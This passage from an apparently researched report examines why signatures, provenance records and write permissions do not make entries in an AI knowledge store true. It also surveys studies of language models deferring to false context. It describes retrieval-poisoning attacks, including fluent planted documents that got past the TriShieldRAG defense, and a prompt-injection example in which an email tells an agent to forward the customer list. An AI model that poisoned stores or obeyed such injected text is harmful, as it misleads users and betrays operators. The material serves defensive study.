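The reported cases show that false content gets into trusted records in several ways that requiring permission to write doesn't prevent. An authorized writer may skip a required review, follow an order to enter something false, or not know the subject. The cases don't show how common this is, because they are only the ones somebody noticed and thought worth reporting, and nobody has counted the accurate entries in comparable stores. The share of affected records ranged from perhaps half of Scots Wikipedia to less than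 one in 20,000 in the Death Master File, and neither figure is a sensible estimate for the retailer's store. For a better estimate, the retailer would have to check a sample of its own entries, including some on subjects where a writer had something to gain.

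## What provenance records and integrity controls certify

Besides restricting who can write to a knowledge store, a company can record each entry's history, sign the entry so that later changes can be detected, and require a second person's approval. Suppose the retailer does all of this for entry (c), which wrongly states that a cleaning product is safe to mix with bleach. As before, the temporary worker misreads the label and believes what they write. A supervisor who knows no chemistry approves the entry, and the company's software signs the file. Nobody forges or tampers with anything, so every record about the entry is accurate even though the entry itself is false.

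### Recording where the entry came from

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published PROV, a general format for provenance records. *PROV-DM*, its data model, describes an item's history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened.

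For the bleach entry, the product label and the finished text are entities, the writing session is an activity, and the worker is an agent acting on the retailer's behalf. A PROV record would accurately show that the session used the label and produced the entry, and that the entry derives from the label.

A companion standard, *PROV-CONSTRAINTS*, defines when such a record is valid. For example, an activity can't use a document before the document exists. A program that applies these rules can catch an impossible history, but the history of the bleach entry is possible. The link from the entry to the label shows that the worker relied on the label, but not whether the worker read it correctly. A colleague who followed the link and looked at the bottle would find the mistake. W3C describes provenance as information that people can use to judge quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

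### Signing the entry

A plain PROV record can be false, since anyone who can edit it could change the worker's name. Digital signatures make such changes detectable. The best-known standard that uses them for media and documents comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Its Content Credentials are signed information that travels with a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives the current version as 2.4 and lists images, video, audio, PDFs and common Office files among the formats it covers. The previous version, which C2PA released in December 2025, added support for unstructured text files, so a plain-text entry can also carry a credential.

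A credential has three parts (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file by the signer or others. The claim ties those statements to the signer, and the signature seals both. Every standard credential must list actions, such as "created" or "edited", and include a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash.

A program that validates the retailer's file would check four things:

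1. The file still matches its hash, so nobody has changed the text since the software signed it.
2. The signature still matches the claim, so nobody has changed the credential.
3. The signer's certificate, a digital identity document, was valid when the software signed. A time stamp from an independent service helps to establish this.
4. The certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's Trust List.

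The bleach entry passes every check. In C2PA's guidance, a file that passes the first three is "Valid", and one that also passes the fourth is "Trusted". "Trusted" is easy to misread, because it means that the signer is on a list. The signer may be the company's software, with no mention of the worker. C2PA leaves individuals' identities out of its core specification to protect privacy, and recommends an extension for anyone who wants to include them.

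C2PA also assesses products that create or check credentials, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by May 14, 2026. The assessment covers security and correct use of the standard, but not whether the people who use a product know what they are writing about.

The C2PA explainer for version 2.4 says that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual", and that credentials do not establish whether the provenance data is true. A signer could claim that someone created a file on Monday when that person had copied it on Friday, and the signature would protect this false statement just as well as a true one.

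The recorded history can also have gaps. If someone edits a file with software that doesn't support credentials, the edit goes unrecorded, and whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for that edit. If the worker had attached a photograph of the label, the software would have checked the photograph's own credential and recorded the result. But credentials don't usually include the source material, so a later reader couldn't repeat the check. This process also doesn't compare the words on the label with the words in the entry.

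C2PA's advice about files with no credential differs slightly between two of its documents. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust these files and warns against judging a file only by its missing credential. In its deployment guidance, it recommends treating them cautiously. Caution makes sense for a photograph from an unknown account, but in the retailer's case it could favor the wrong source, because the chemist's warning about toxic gas is in an ordinary unsigned email.

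Some researchers doubt that the credentials are reliable even for their intended purpose. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski and colleagues (2026) call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Fixing the specifications would make forgery harder, but the bleach entry would still pass because nobody forged it.

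When an assistant's search software splits a signed file into chunks, the chunks no longer have the file's credential attached. The retailer would have to validate each file before splitting it and pass the result along with each chunk.

### Reviewing the entry and building the index

Software companies face a related problem, since an attacker can alter a program at any point between its author and its users. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), now at version 1.2, is an industry specification for preventing this. It covers software rather than facts, but the retailer could apply it by keeping its help pages in a code repository and having an automated system build the assistant's search index from them.

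The repository would confirm the worker's identity and record the change. At SLSA's strictest level for source code, it would also require a second person's approval. The build system would then sign a record of which version of the pages it used. Anyone could confirm that the index contains exactly the text the supervisor approved, including the sentence about bleach.

Under SLSA, source code has integrity if it represents its producer's intent, went through the expected process and hasn't changed since it was accepted. The bleach entry meets all three conditions, including the first, because the retailer intended to publish it. SLSA expressly doesn't cover code quality or organizations that deliberately produce harmful software. It also lists three ways review can fail that it doesn't currently address: two trusted people may collude, an author may trick a reviewer, or a reviewer may approve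 changes without looking. The supervisor looked but couldn't judge the claim, so approving it was much like approving it without looking.

The specification is more useful against insiders who break the rules. In one of its examples, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency service, changed it to redirect funds to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught the change, and enforced review might also have stopped the employee who changed Grok's instructions. SLSA also warns against exceptions to review. In another example, a company reviews every change except those to documentation, and an attacker gets a harmful program through by disguising it as a help file. In a knowledge store, attackers would target the documentation itself, so the same exception would remove the control altogether.

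SLSA's principle "Trust code, not individuals" recommends tracing software back to its source code instead of relying on people with write access, who make mistakes, lose their passwords and sometimes act maliciously. This works for software because the code determines what the program will do, so a sufficiently careful reader can find the problem in the text. But reading a sentence about a disk failure in last March's outage, however carefully, can't show whether the disk failed.

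### What archivists mean by a reliable record

A genuine document can contain a lie, a problem archivists worked on long before anyone built a knowledge store. In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), the archival scholar Luciana Duranti called a record authentic if it is what it is claimed to be, and reliable if it can stand for the facts it is about. InterPARES, a research project on electronic records that Duranti directed, later defined reliability as "the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact" and treated accuracy, meaning correctness and freedom from error, as a separate property.

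The bleach entry is authentic, because the worker did write it on that date, but it is inaccurate. It is harder to tell whether the entry is reliable in the archivists' sense. Archivists judge reliability by how complete a record is and how well its creator controlled the process of making it, so an entry with every field filled in and an approval attached might do well. Reliability in this sense is a presumption based on procedure, which differs from how often a source's statements are true. The presumption is better founded than an inference from permission alone, because it rests on how someone made the record as well as whether they were allowed to.

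Duranti also tied a record's reliability to how its author creates it and its authenticity to what happens to it afterwards. Signatures and secure storage can preserve an entry's original reliability, but they can't increase it.

The international standard for records management, ISO 15489-1 (2016), lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability as the characteristics of an "authoritative" record. Authenticity concerns who created the record and when, while reliability concerns whether people can trust the contents as a full and accurate account of the facts. The standard recommends that people with direct knowledge of an event, or systems routinely used for the work, create the record at the time or soon afterwards. English law on business records sets a similar condition about personal knowledge.

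The temporary worker had no direct knowledge of how the product reacts with bleach, so the entry does not follow ISO's advice, even though its paperwork is in order. An engineer who opened the server and wrote up the outage the same morning would have followed the advice, but might still have blamed the wrong part.

### Two models of integrity

Kenneth Biba set out an early computer security theory of how to keep data sound in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for MITRE. Biba gave every user, program and file an integrity level. Under the strict version of the policy, a program may write only to files at its own level or below, and may read only files at its own level or above. Doubtful material at a low level therefore can't reach important files at a higher one.

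Suppose the retailer puts its staff and help pages at level 2 and its customers at level 1. Customers then can't alter the help pages, and an assistant running at level 2 can't read customers' reviews, even one that correctly warns of choking fumes. The assistant can read the temporary worker's bleach entry, because the worker is on the staff. The level reflects the writer's rank, which is some evidence of truth if the retailer promotes people for accuracy, but the model doesn't require that.

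Biba also described a more flexible policy, in which a program that reads a lower-level file drops to that file's level. An AI agent that read a stranger's web page would drop to the web's level and could no longer write to the help pages, so it couldn't add a rumor from that page to them as company policy. The policy would not stop an agent from misreading a colleague's email and writing the mistake into the help pages, because the email and the agent have the same level.

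Ten years later, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, a security specialist at an accounting firm, argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses need something different. They drew on bookkeeping, where the main dangers are fraud and error by authorized staff. In the Clark-Wilson model, people can change protected data only through approved procedures. Someone must have certified that each procedure leaves the data in a valid state, as a bookkeeping program does when it records every payment in two accounts that must balance. The system keeps a list of which person may run which procedure on which data, and a log that lets an auditor reconstruct every change. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

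Clark and Wilson also required separation of duties. When a company buys something, one employee places the order, another records what arrives, and a third pays only if the order, the delivery record and the invoice agree. An employee who invents an order can't get it paid without help, because the employee who records deliveries will see that nothing arrived.

Clark and Wilson's model distinguishes internal consistency, where the records agree with each other, from external consistency, where they agree with the world. A stock ledger can balance while half the stock is missing. A computer usually can't check the stock directly, so the model relies on separating duties to keep the records accurate, and on periodic checks, such as an auditor comparing the ledger with what is in the warehouse.

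Of the controls in the two models, only a check against the outside world tests whether an entry is true. Approved procedures would accept the bleach entry if the form had a box marked "safe to mix" and the worker ticked it. Separating duties helps when the second person looks at the goods, but a supervisor who looks only at the worker's text is relying on the worker's reading of the label. Comparing the entry with the manufacturer's safety data sheet or asking the chemist to test the product would reveal the error. The data sheet could also be wrong, but its writers presumably tested the product.

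Such checks are expensive, and some are no longer possible, for example if the retailer has thrown away the failed disk. A sensible retailer would check every safety claim and only a sample of the rest.

### "Trusted" in computer security

Security engineers use "trusted" in a way that surprises outsiders. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* cites a US National Security Agency (NSA) definition in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's hypothetical example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat without authorization is trusted but not trustworthy.

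In this sense, the temporary worker became a trusted part of the retailer's assistant on their first morning, because their mistakes could now reach customers. "Trusted" here describes how much harm the worker could do, so treating it as a reason to believe the worker would reverse its meaning. An engineer would see a long list of trusted writers as a warning.

The same word appears in systems that label the data an AI agent handles. Microsoft researchers describe one, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). It guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. FIDES labels each piece of data by how much it may influence the agent's actions, and separately by who may see it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the less trusted label, much as in Biba's flexible policy. Before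 the agent uses a tool, FIDES checks the label against a fixed rule.

Suppose the retailer's agent reads a stranger's email with an instruction to forward the customer list. The agent's next action then depends on untrusted data, so a rule can block it from sending anything. FIDES can also keep untrusted text out of the main model's view and use a separate model to extract a limited answer from it. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, likewise records where each value came from and applies rules to it. These rules hold even if the attacker's wording fools the model, so they are a real improvement on asking a model to be careful.

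The label still comes from whoever configures the system. If the retailer labels its knowledge store as trusted and all email as untrusted, the bleach entry gets a better label than the chemist's warning. Those labels are defensible for deciding which sources may give the assistant commands, since an attacker can send an email more easily than edit the store, but they rank the less accurate source higher on chemistry. An assistant could use the label to decide what may direct its actions and separately estimate what is true.

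### Defenses for stores that attackers can write to

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works, published up to April 2026, on the security of assistants that answer from documents. In 42 of them, the attack begins by putting bad material into the store, but only four of the defenses work mainly on the store's integrity and provenance. Two of those four control or record how material enters and supports answers, and the other two trace bad answers afterwards. Most defenses act later, when the assistant searches or writes its answer. Many look for text that seems abnormal, but recent attacks use fluent text that fits in with its surroundings.

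Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested a layered defense against attackers who have ordinary write access. These attackers aren't insiders. They can add documents to a store that many people edit, such as a shared wiki, but they can't touch the search software or the models. TriShieldRAG checks material in three places:

- As a document enters the store, a filter scores it for repetitive wording, for suspicious features such as the phrase "verified records", and for how unusual it is compared with the rest of the store.
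- After a search, a formula gives each document a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
- Models from three companies then answer from the surviving documents, and the system accepts an answer if at least two agree. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and takes the result of a second vote.

The trust score is 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance. Provenance is 1 for a curated source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one labeled as poisoned. Consistency measures how many words a document shares with the other retrieved documents. A document from a curated source therefore scores at least 0.45 even if it shares no words with the others, so the second check can never drop it. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee for good documents, but it would protect the bleach entry equally well. That entry would also score zero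 for repetition and suspicious phrasing, because it is an ordinary sentence.

The test used about 2.7 million passages and 100 questions, with five false documents for each question. Against an existing attack, TriShieldRAG cut the share of questions that got the attacker's answer from 79% to 1%. The researchers then stopped repeating the target question at the start of each false document and gave the document a plausible title. All 500 documents passed the first filter, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% for an assistant with no defense. On a second collection, it succeeded 85% of the time with TriShieldRAG and 86% with no defense.

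The later checks failed because they all depended on the same retrieved documents. False documents written to support one claim tend to share vocabulary, which raised their consistency scores. Mohanty and colleagues write that "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures." When every retrieved document was false, the three models agreed at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. The paper also concedes that its provenance scores rested on an unrealistic assumption, since the experiment labeled the attacker's documents as poisoned. A defender who could do that would already have solved the problem.

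The RAGShield project studies a different attacker, an insider with valid credentials who edits one number in a genuine document, for example raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit barely changes the document's vector, so methods that compare vectors miss it. RAGShield extracts the number and compares it with several other sources and with a calendar of when such figures legitimately change. Of these defenses, it comes closest to Clark and Wilson's outside check, but it compares documents with other documents, and it needs sources that didn't copy the altered figure.

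Another approach looks for false entries after they have entered the store. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a system that starts when a user reports a wrong answer. In the paper's example, an assistant has named Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. RAGOrigin ranks the store's texts by similarity to the question and divides them into small batches. It has the model answer from one batch at a time and checks whether the model repeats the wrong answer. Once enough batches have produced different answers, RAGOrigin stops and treats the texts covered so far as suspects.

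It then scores each suspect text on how close it is to the question in the search index, how well its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model toward the wrong answer. The system averages these scores and uses clustering to separate the texts likely to be responsible from the rest, so nobody has to guess their number in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested it against 15 kinds of attack on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and compared it with eight other methods. They report that it consistently found the planted texts with high accuracy, including when several attackers had targeted one question.

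RAGOrigin depends on someone noticing that an answer is wrong and reporting it honestly. If a customer reported a correct warning about bleach as wrong, the method could trace that warning to its source just as efficiently. The tests used texts that attackers had planted, so they don't show how well the method would find an honest mistake. It would probably flag the bleach entry, which closely matches the question and supports the wrong answer. The retailer would still need a record of who wrote the entry to identify the worker.

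### How much a valid signature adds

Provenance is therefore most useful once something has gone wrong, or when somebody has a reason to check. The retailer can find the worker, learn about the misread label and correct everything else the worker took from it. If two entries mention a rival's recall, their histories may show that both came from one memo, so the second adds no support. Authenticated names also deter carelessness and let the retailer record how often each writer is right, which it couldn't do if people could write under each other's names.

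A signature can be evidence of truth. If signing deters liars and keeps out forgers, signed entries should be true more often than unsigned ones, and an assistant should believe them more. This argument has limits, which the invented figures from the earlier calculation roughly show.

Authorized writers in that example were right 93.6% of the time on ordinary questions, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 14.6. If outsiders forge 5% of the entries that appear to come from authorized writers, and every forgery is false, the chance that an entry is correct falls to 88.9% and the ratio to about 8. An entry reporting a recall would then raise the recall's probability from 2% to 14%. A valid signature rules out the forgeries, which restores the ratio of 14.6 and raises the probability to 23%. The signature can't make an entry more reliable than its writer, and it adds nothing if nobody was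 forging entries.

On questions whose answers someone wants to falsify, the ratio for authorized writers was only about 2. A signature doesn't change that ratio, because the deceivers among them sign their entries with their own accounts.

Deterrence could push the figure higher, but this depends on how companies use signatures. C2PA advises buyers to ask whether a product attaches credentials automatically. This is good advice for coverage, but an automatic signature doesn't show that the writer considered whether the entry was true.

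Signatures establish much more when the fact is a declared one. If the director who sets refund terms signs a notice giving customers 30 days, a valid signature establishes nearly everything an assistant needs to know about entry (a), apart from whether a later notice has replaced it. The chemist could sign a statement about bleach with the same software, but the signature would establish only that the statement came from the chemist, and the reason to believe it would still be the chemist's test.

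## How far language models defer to their context

An assistant that weighed evidence well would trust the retailer's entry about refunds more than its entry about mixing a cleaning product with bleach. Researchers have tested whether language models make such distinctions, usually by giving a model a question along with a false statement and recording whether it repeats the statement. Models often repeat it, even when they had just answered the question correctly. It is harder to establish whether they also believe it.

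### When a document contradicts what the model learned

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that a model's apparent preference for memory or context depends on how researchers write the conflict between them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in passages with wrong ones, and models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported false answers, and models adopted those answers about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these seemingly contradictory results are compatible. A swapped name often clashes with the rest of its passage, which is a clue that the name is wrong, while a fluent passage contains no such clue.

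ClashEval (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, was an early benchmark for conflicts between a model's own answer and a document in its context. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) describes how ClashEval used a model to change the dosages in pages of drug information. The models of that time are now old, but later researchers have built on ClashEval's measures, which separate how often a model keeps a right answer when the document is wrong from how often it accepts a correction when its own answer is wrong.

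Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put one false sentence before each question. In a second version, the model first answered unaided and then received the false sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. On 100 of the questions, the prompt also specified which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

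| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

After giving their own answers, GPT-5.5 and Llama switched to the false answer more often when the fact was obscure. GPT-5.5 switched on 95% of the most obscure questions and 71% of the best-known ones, and Llama switched on 85% and 54%. Gemini switched almost every time in both groups.

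These percentages exaggerate how much knowledge the models gave up. With no document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced a wrong answer or a guess. But ignorance can't fully explain the results. In another version, the prompt merely reminded the model of its earlier answer, and GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer to 98% of the questions it had previously got right, while Claude did so for 93%.

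The instructions made the biggest difference. When the prompt told Claude and GPT-5.5 to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they rarely repeated the false answer, even though it was still in the prompt. They could still produce the right answer after reading a wrong one. When given the bare sentence without those instructions, they had apparently treated it as material they were supposed to answer from. Operators often tell models to do this, as OpenAI's sample code does. An assistant with that instruction could repeat the bleach entry to a customer even if it would have warned that customer had the store been empty.

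In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) started with advanced questions in health, psychology and economics and kept the 86 that all five of their models usually answered correctly. They then had a language model write a document supporting the most plausible wrong answer to each question. The five models adopted the document's answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others. Since the researchers had checked that the models knew the answers, this is better evidence than the film questions that a document can override a model's knowledge.

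Only about a third of the replies warned the reader that the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. Gemini and the two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Many chat products hide that reasoning by default.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models practical writing tasks based on the same false documents. Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models did. GPT-5.4 was more willing to do the tasks, but it corrected the false claim more often than any other model that complied. None of the five models became consistently more cautious as the subject grew riskier, the document looked more credible and the stakes rose.

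### Documents against users

The user is often a second source of claims, and sometimes contradicts the store. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of users and documents on 27 models answering everyday reasoning and arithmetic questions. A prompt could contain an answer from the user, an answer from a document, both or neither, and each answer could be right or wrong. The researchers estimated how much a correct assertion from each source raised the odds that the model would answer correctly.

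Documents influenced answers more than users did in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, a correct document multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 10.5, and a correct user multiplied them by about 7.9. The odds were about 70 times higher when the model already knew the answer.

This preference for documents was fairly weak and depended on wording. In the simplest prompts, the user and the document each asserted an answer in a stock sentence. When the researchers instead used claims written to fit each question, the two sources had almost the same influence. Being in a document seems to help a well-written claim less, perhaps because the claim is already persuasive. The Llama models gave more weight to users than to documents until their developers trained them to follow instructions, after which they gave more weight to documents.

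Most of the 27 models were poor at telling helpful claims from harmful ones. On average, they kept a right answer 31% of the time when a document asserted a wrong one, and they accepted a document's correction 90% of the time. After Li and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of good and bad assertions, it kept 67% of its right answers, up from 18%, but the share of corrections it accepted fell from 92% to 65%. The models in this study, mainly GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3, are now old, so the exact percentages probably don't describe current assistants.

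### Questions the model can't answer alone

A model has learned nothing in training that it could use to check the retailer's account of last March's outage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) comes closest to testing this situation, although it used general questions. It tested three models that are tiny by current standards, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It gave each model five passages and told it to abstain if they didn't contain enough information.

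When none of the passages held an answer, the models abstained at least 99% of the time. When one of the five passages supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the time on average. Setiawan also tried other instructions and two automatic checks, and pooled the results. Of the 2,350 answers the models gave with a misleading passage present, 59.6% repeated its false answer, 36.2% were wrong in another way and 4.3% were correct.

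The low share of correct answers is less damning given that the models could answer only 12% of these questions without any passages, so there was seldom a correct answer for the passages to override. The more useful finding is that telling a model to abstain when it lacks information doesn't protect against false information, because a passage that wrongly attributes the outage to a disk answers the question as fully as an accurate one.

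One of the automatic checks withheld the model's answer from the passages if it disagreed with the model's answer from memory. This cut the rate of answering from 41.6% to 13.3%. But when the passages were good, the check also withheld about half of the answers that the models would otherwise have got right. A retailer using this kind of check would lose many correct answers about its own affairs.

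### Which source a model prefers

Two entries can also contradict each other, and a model may then be influenced by who supposedly wrote them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested this in 13 open-weight models with 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Each pair described an invented person, building or other thing and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The models therefore couldn't use knowledge from training to choose between the two versions, which were equally plausible.

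The researchers first showed a model both descriptions without sources and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then added a source to each description and measured the change. For example, if an answer's probability rose from 50% to 70% when it was attributed to a government agency and the other answer to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency would be 20 percentage points. They presented every pair in both orders because models also tend to favor an answer based on its position.

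The models generally preferred claims from government agencies to those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred claims with a source to claims without one, and newspapers with larger circulations to those with smaller ones. They preferred people with academic titles only slightly to people without them.

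This ranking isn't unreasonable as a rule of thumb. But Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Like Oppenheimer, the retailer's chemist is an individual with expertise in the subject at hand. A model that generally favors institutions might well prefer an unsigned company page to a named employee, even on the subject that employee knows best.

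Repetition could reverse the ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

- Two users each supplied an identical table that contradicted the agency. The preference moved toward the users by about 34 points on average.
- One user's table appeared twice. The preference moved by about 30 points, although nobody new had said anything.
- Two users' names stood above a single table. The preference moved by only about 6 points, and the models still sided with the agency.

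The models thus responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people supporting a claim. This is close to the opposite of what they should do, because copies of a claim add no evidence. It is also a practical problem for knowledge stores, where overlapping chunks can repeat a sentence. If these results carry over, the overlap alone could make the retailer's assistant favor that sentence over a contradictory entry from a better source.

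Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models they tested, to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original answered them without the repetition. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. When an unsourced claim appeared twice and contradicted a government source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's preference for the government source, measured without repetition, also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

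That is a promising result for one small model in a simple test. The method preserves whatever preferences the model already had, so it would also preserve a mistaken preference for one department's pages over another's. All 13 models in the study are small or old, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. When given the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, most models still chose a side most of the time.

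### How current models treat reliable-looking sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested much stronger models: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a claim in favor of a plausible wrong answer. They kept the claim the same but changed who made it.

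The models followed a claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the prompt gave the source's past accuracy, the models followed more accurate sources more. When the user and a trustworthy-looking source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. This behavior is roughly what the evidence in the prompt would justify, although in these tests that evidence happened to support wrong answers.

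But the models had no way to check the description of the source. Anyone who can add an entry to a knowledge store can also write that its author has been right 95% of the time. Answers from a lookup tool that the model had called itself were especially persuasive, and for most models they were nearly as persuasive when a user merely reported what the tool had returned.

Caution had a drawback here too. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but also much harder to correct. It adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When a source described as trustworthy made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. In half of the cases, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Instructions that reduced deference to the user also reduced deference to good sources. An operator who wants an assistant to question entry (c) may find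 that it also questions the new refund period.

Models can sometimes ignore a source's reputation when told to. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that the names of news outlets affected how credible models that process both images and text found an article. Telling the models to ignore the outlet and weigh only the evidence in the article removed 89% of the effect. That instruction would be useful for an article that contains evidence, but the retailer's entries are mostly assertions without any.

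### When a citation makes things worse

People often add a citation to make a claim more credible. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested how citations affect language models, using about 220,000 prompts on law, medicine, science and general knowledge. They paired true and false claims with real and invented citations, and also tested the models without citations. Another model judged whether each reply was factually wrong, and its judgments agreed well with those of human reviewers on a sample.

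Adding an invented citation to true claims increased the rate of wrong replies in all seven models, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. The rate rose from 18% to 37% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 32% to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. The journal's prestige and the author's apparent origin made almost no difference.

When the claims were false, invented citations reduced errors in three models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and increased them in three others. If a citation makes a model do worse on true claims and better on false ones, the model may have become more likely to reject any claim, without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

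The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers had no proper citations for the general-knowledge claims, so they borrowed real ones from other subjects, and a model might reasonably object to a medical paper cited for a fact about geography. The judge also labeled replies as wrong in general, so some of the extra errors may not be denials of the claim. Even so, the study undermines the common assumption that adding a source to an entry reliably makes a model more likely to accept it. Adding one can also make the model reject a true entry.

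### Following a claim and believing it

A model that repeats a false entry might believe it, or might only be doing what the prompt seems to ask. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) needed to distinguish these cases in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* because they were trying to create a model that believed whatever they put in its prompt. Such a model would help safety researchers study how an AI system behaves when it is mistaken about its situation, for example about whether anyone is testing it.

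Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in a labeled part of the prompt and asked questions that depended on it. For example, one prompt said that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a question asked how many meters above sea level Canada's capital is. They counted a reply as belief only if it relied on the false fact and neither the reply nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the prompt as its source.

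By this measure, the unmodified model, Qwen3-8B, scored close to zero in the main tests. It sometimes went along with the false fact, but then nearly always attributed it to the prompt. In a smaller test with 80 other facts, it went along in 30% of replies and left out the source in 8%.

But an assistant can name a source and also believe it. One that says "our policy page gives 30 days" may be fully confident that the period is 30 days, and most operators would want it to mention the page. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The last layer's numbers determine the next word. A method called the Jacobian lens translates a middle layer's numbers into the form the last layer uses, so researchers can see which words the model is tending toward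 partway through its processing.

The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in those middle layers. In the unmodified model, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The researchers also trained a version of the model on documents about many false facts, and each document began by stating its fact. In that version, the words appeared about as strongly for a new false fact in the prompt as for a true one.

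This is good evidence that the unmodified model registered the facts as false, but it has limits. Finding the word "wrong" in a middle layer doesn't show that it influenced the answer. In the main measurement, the unmodified model was also processing replies written by the trained version instead of writing its own. It may have been reacting to those replies, although the results were similar when the researchers used the prompt alone. The main results come from one small model. Larger models contain more knowledge, so they may be better at detecting false facts, but they won't necessarily act on what they detect.

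The film questions support the same distinction in larger models. If GPT-5.5 had come to believe the false sentence, an instruction to use its own knowledge should have made little difference. Results from Shapira and colleagues point the other way. They told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the score depended on factual correctness. The user's false claim still changed answers about as much as when the user would see them, so the models weren't just trying to please the user. The wrong answers were plausible and the questions difficult, so a model may well have been unsure. Models probably go along with claims they can recognize as false and are persuaded by some that they can't.

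The retailer faces both problems. The model may well represent the bleach entry as false and still repeat it, in which case better instructions could help. But it probably contains nothing that would mark the outage report as false. Sutradhar and Roger saw a related pattern with invented events set after the model's training. Even their trained versions tended to attribute those facts to the prompt, apparently because they had no other information about the events.

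Training can also remove the distinction. After the model was trained on 10,000 false facts, its score for belief on simple questions rose from 9% to 86%. The experiment was meant to produce this effect, but the result should concern any company that trains an assistant to state stored content as its own knowledge. The assistant may stop saying where a claim came from, which would remove one of the few clues a customer could use to question it.

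### What one planted passage can do

Security researchers study the same tendency by planting false passages in a store. A few passages, sometimes just one, can control the answer to a question, but this depends heavily on the system around the model. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested four systems built on the same model, GPT-5-mini, with 921 questions and one planted passage for each. The store always held correct evidence too.

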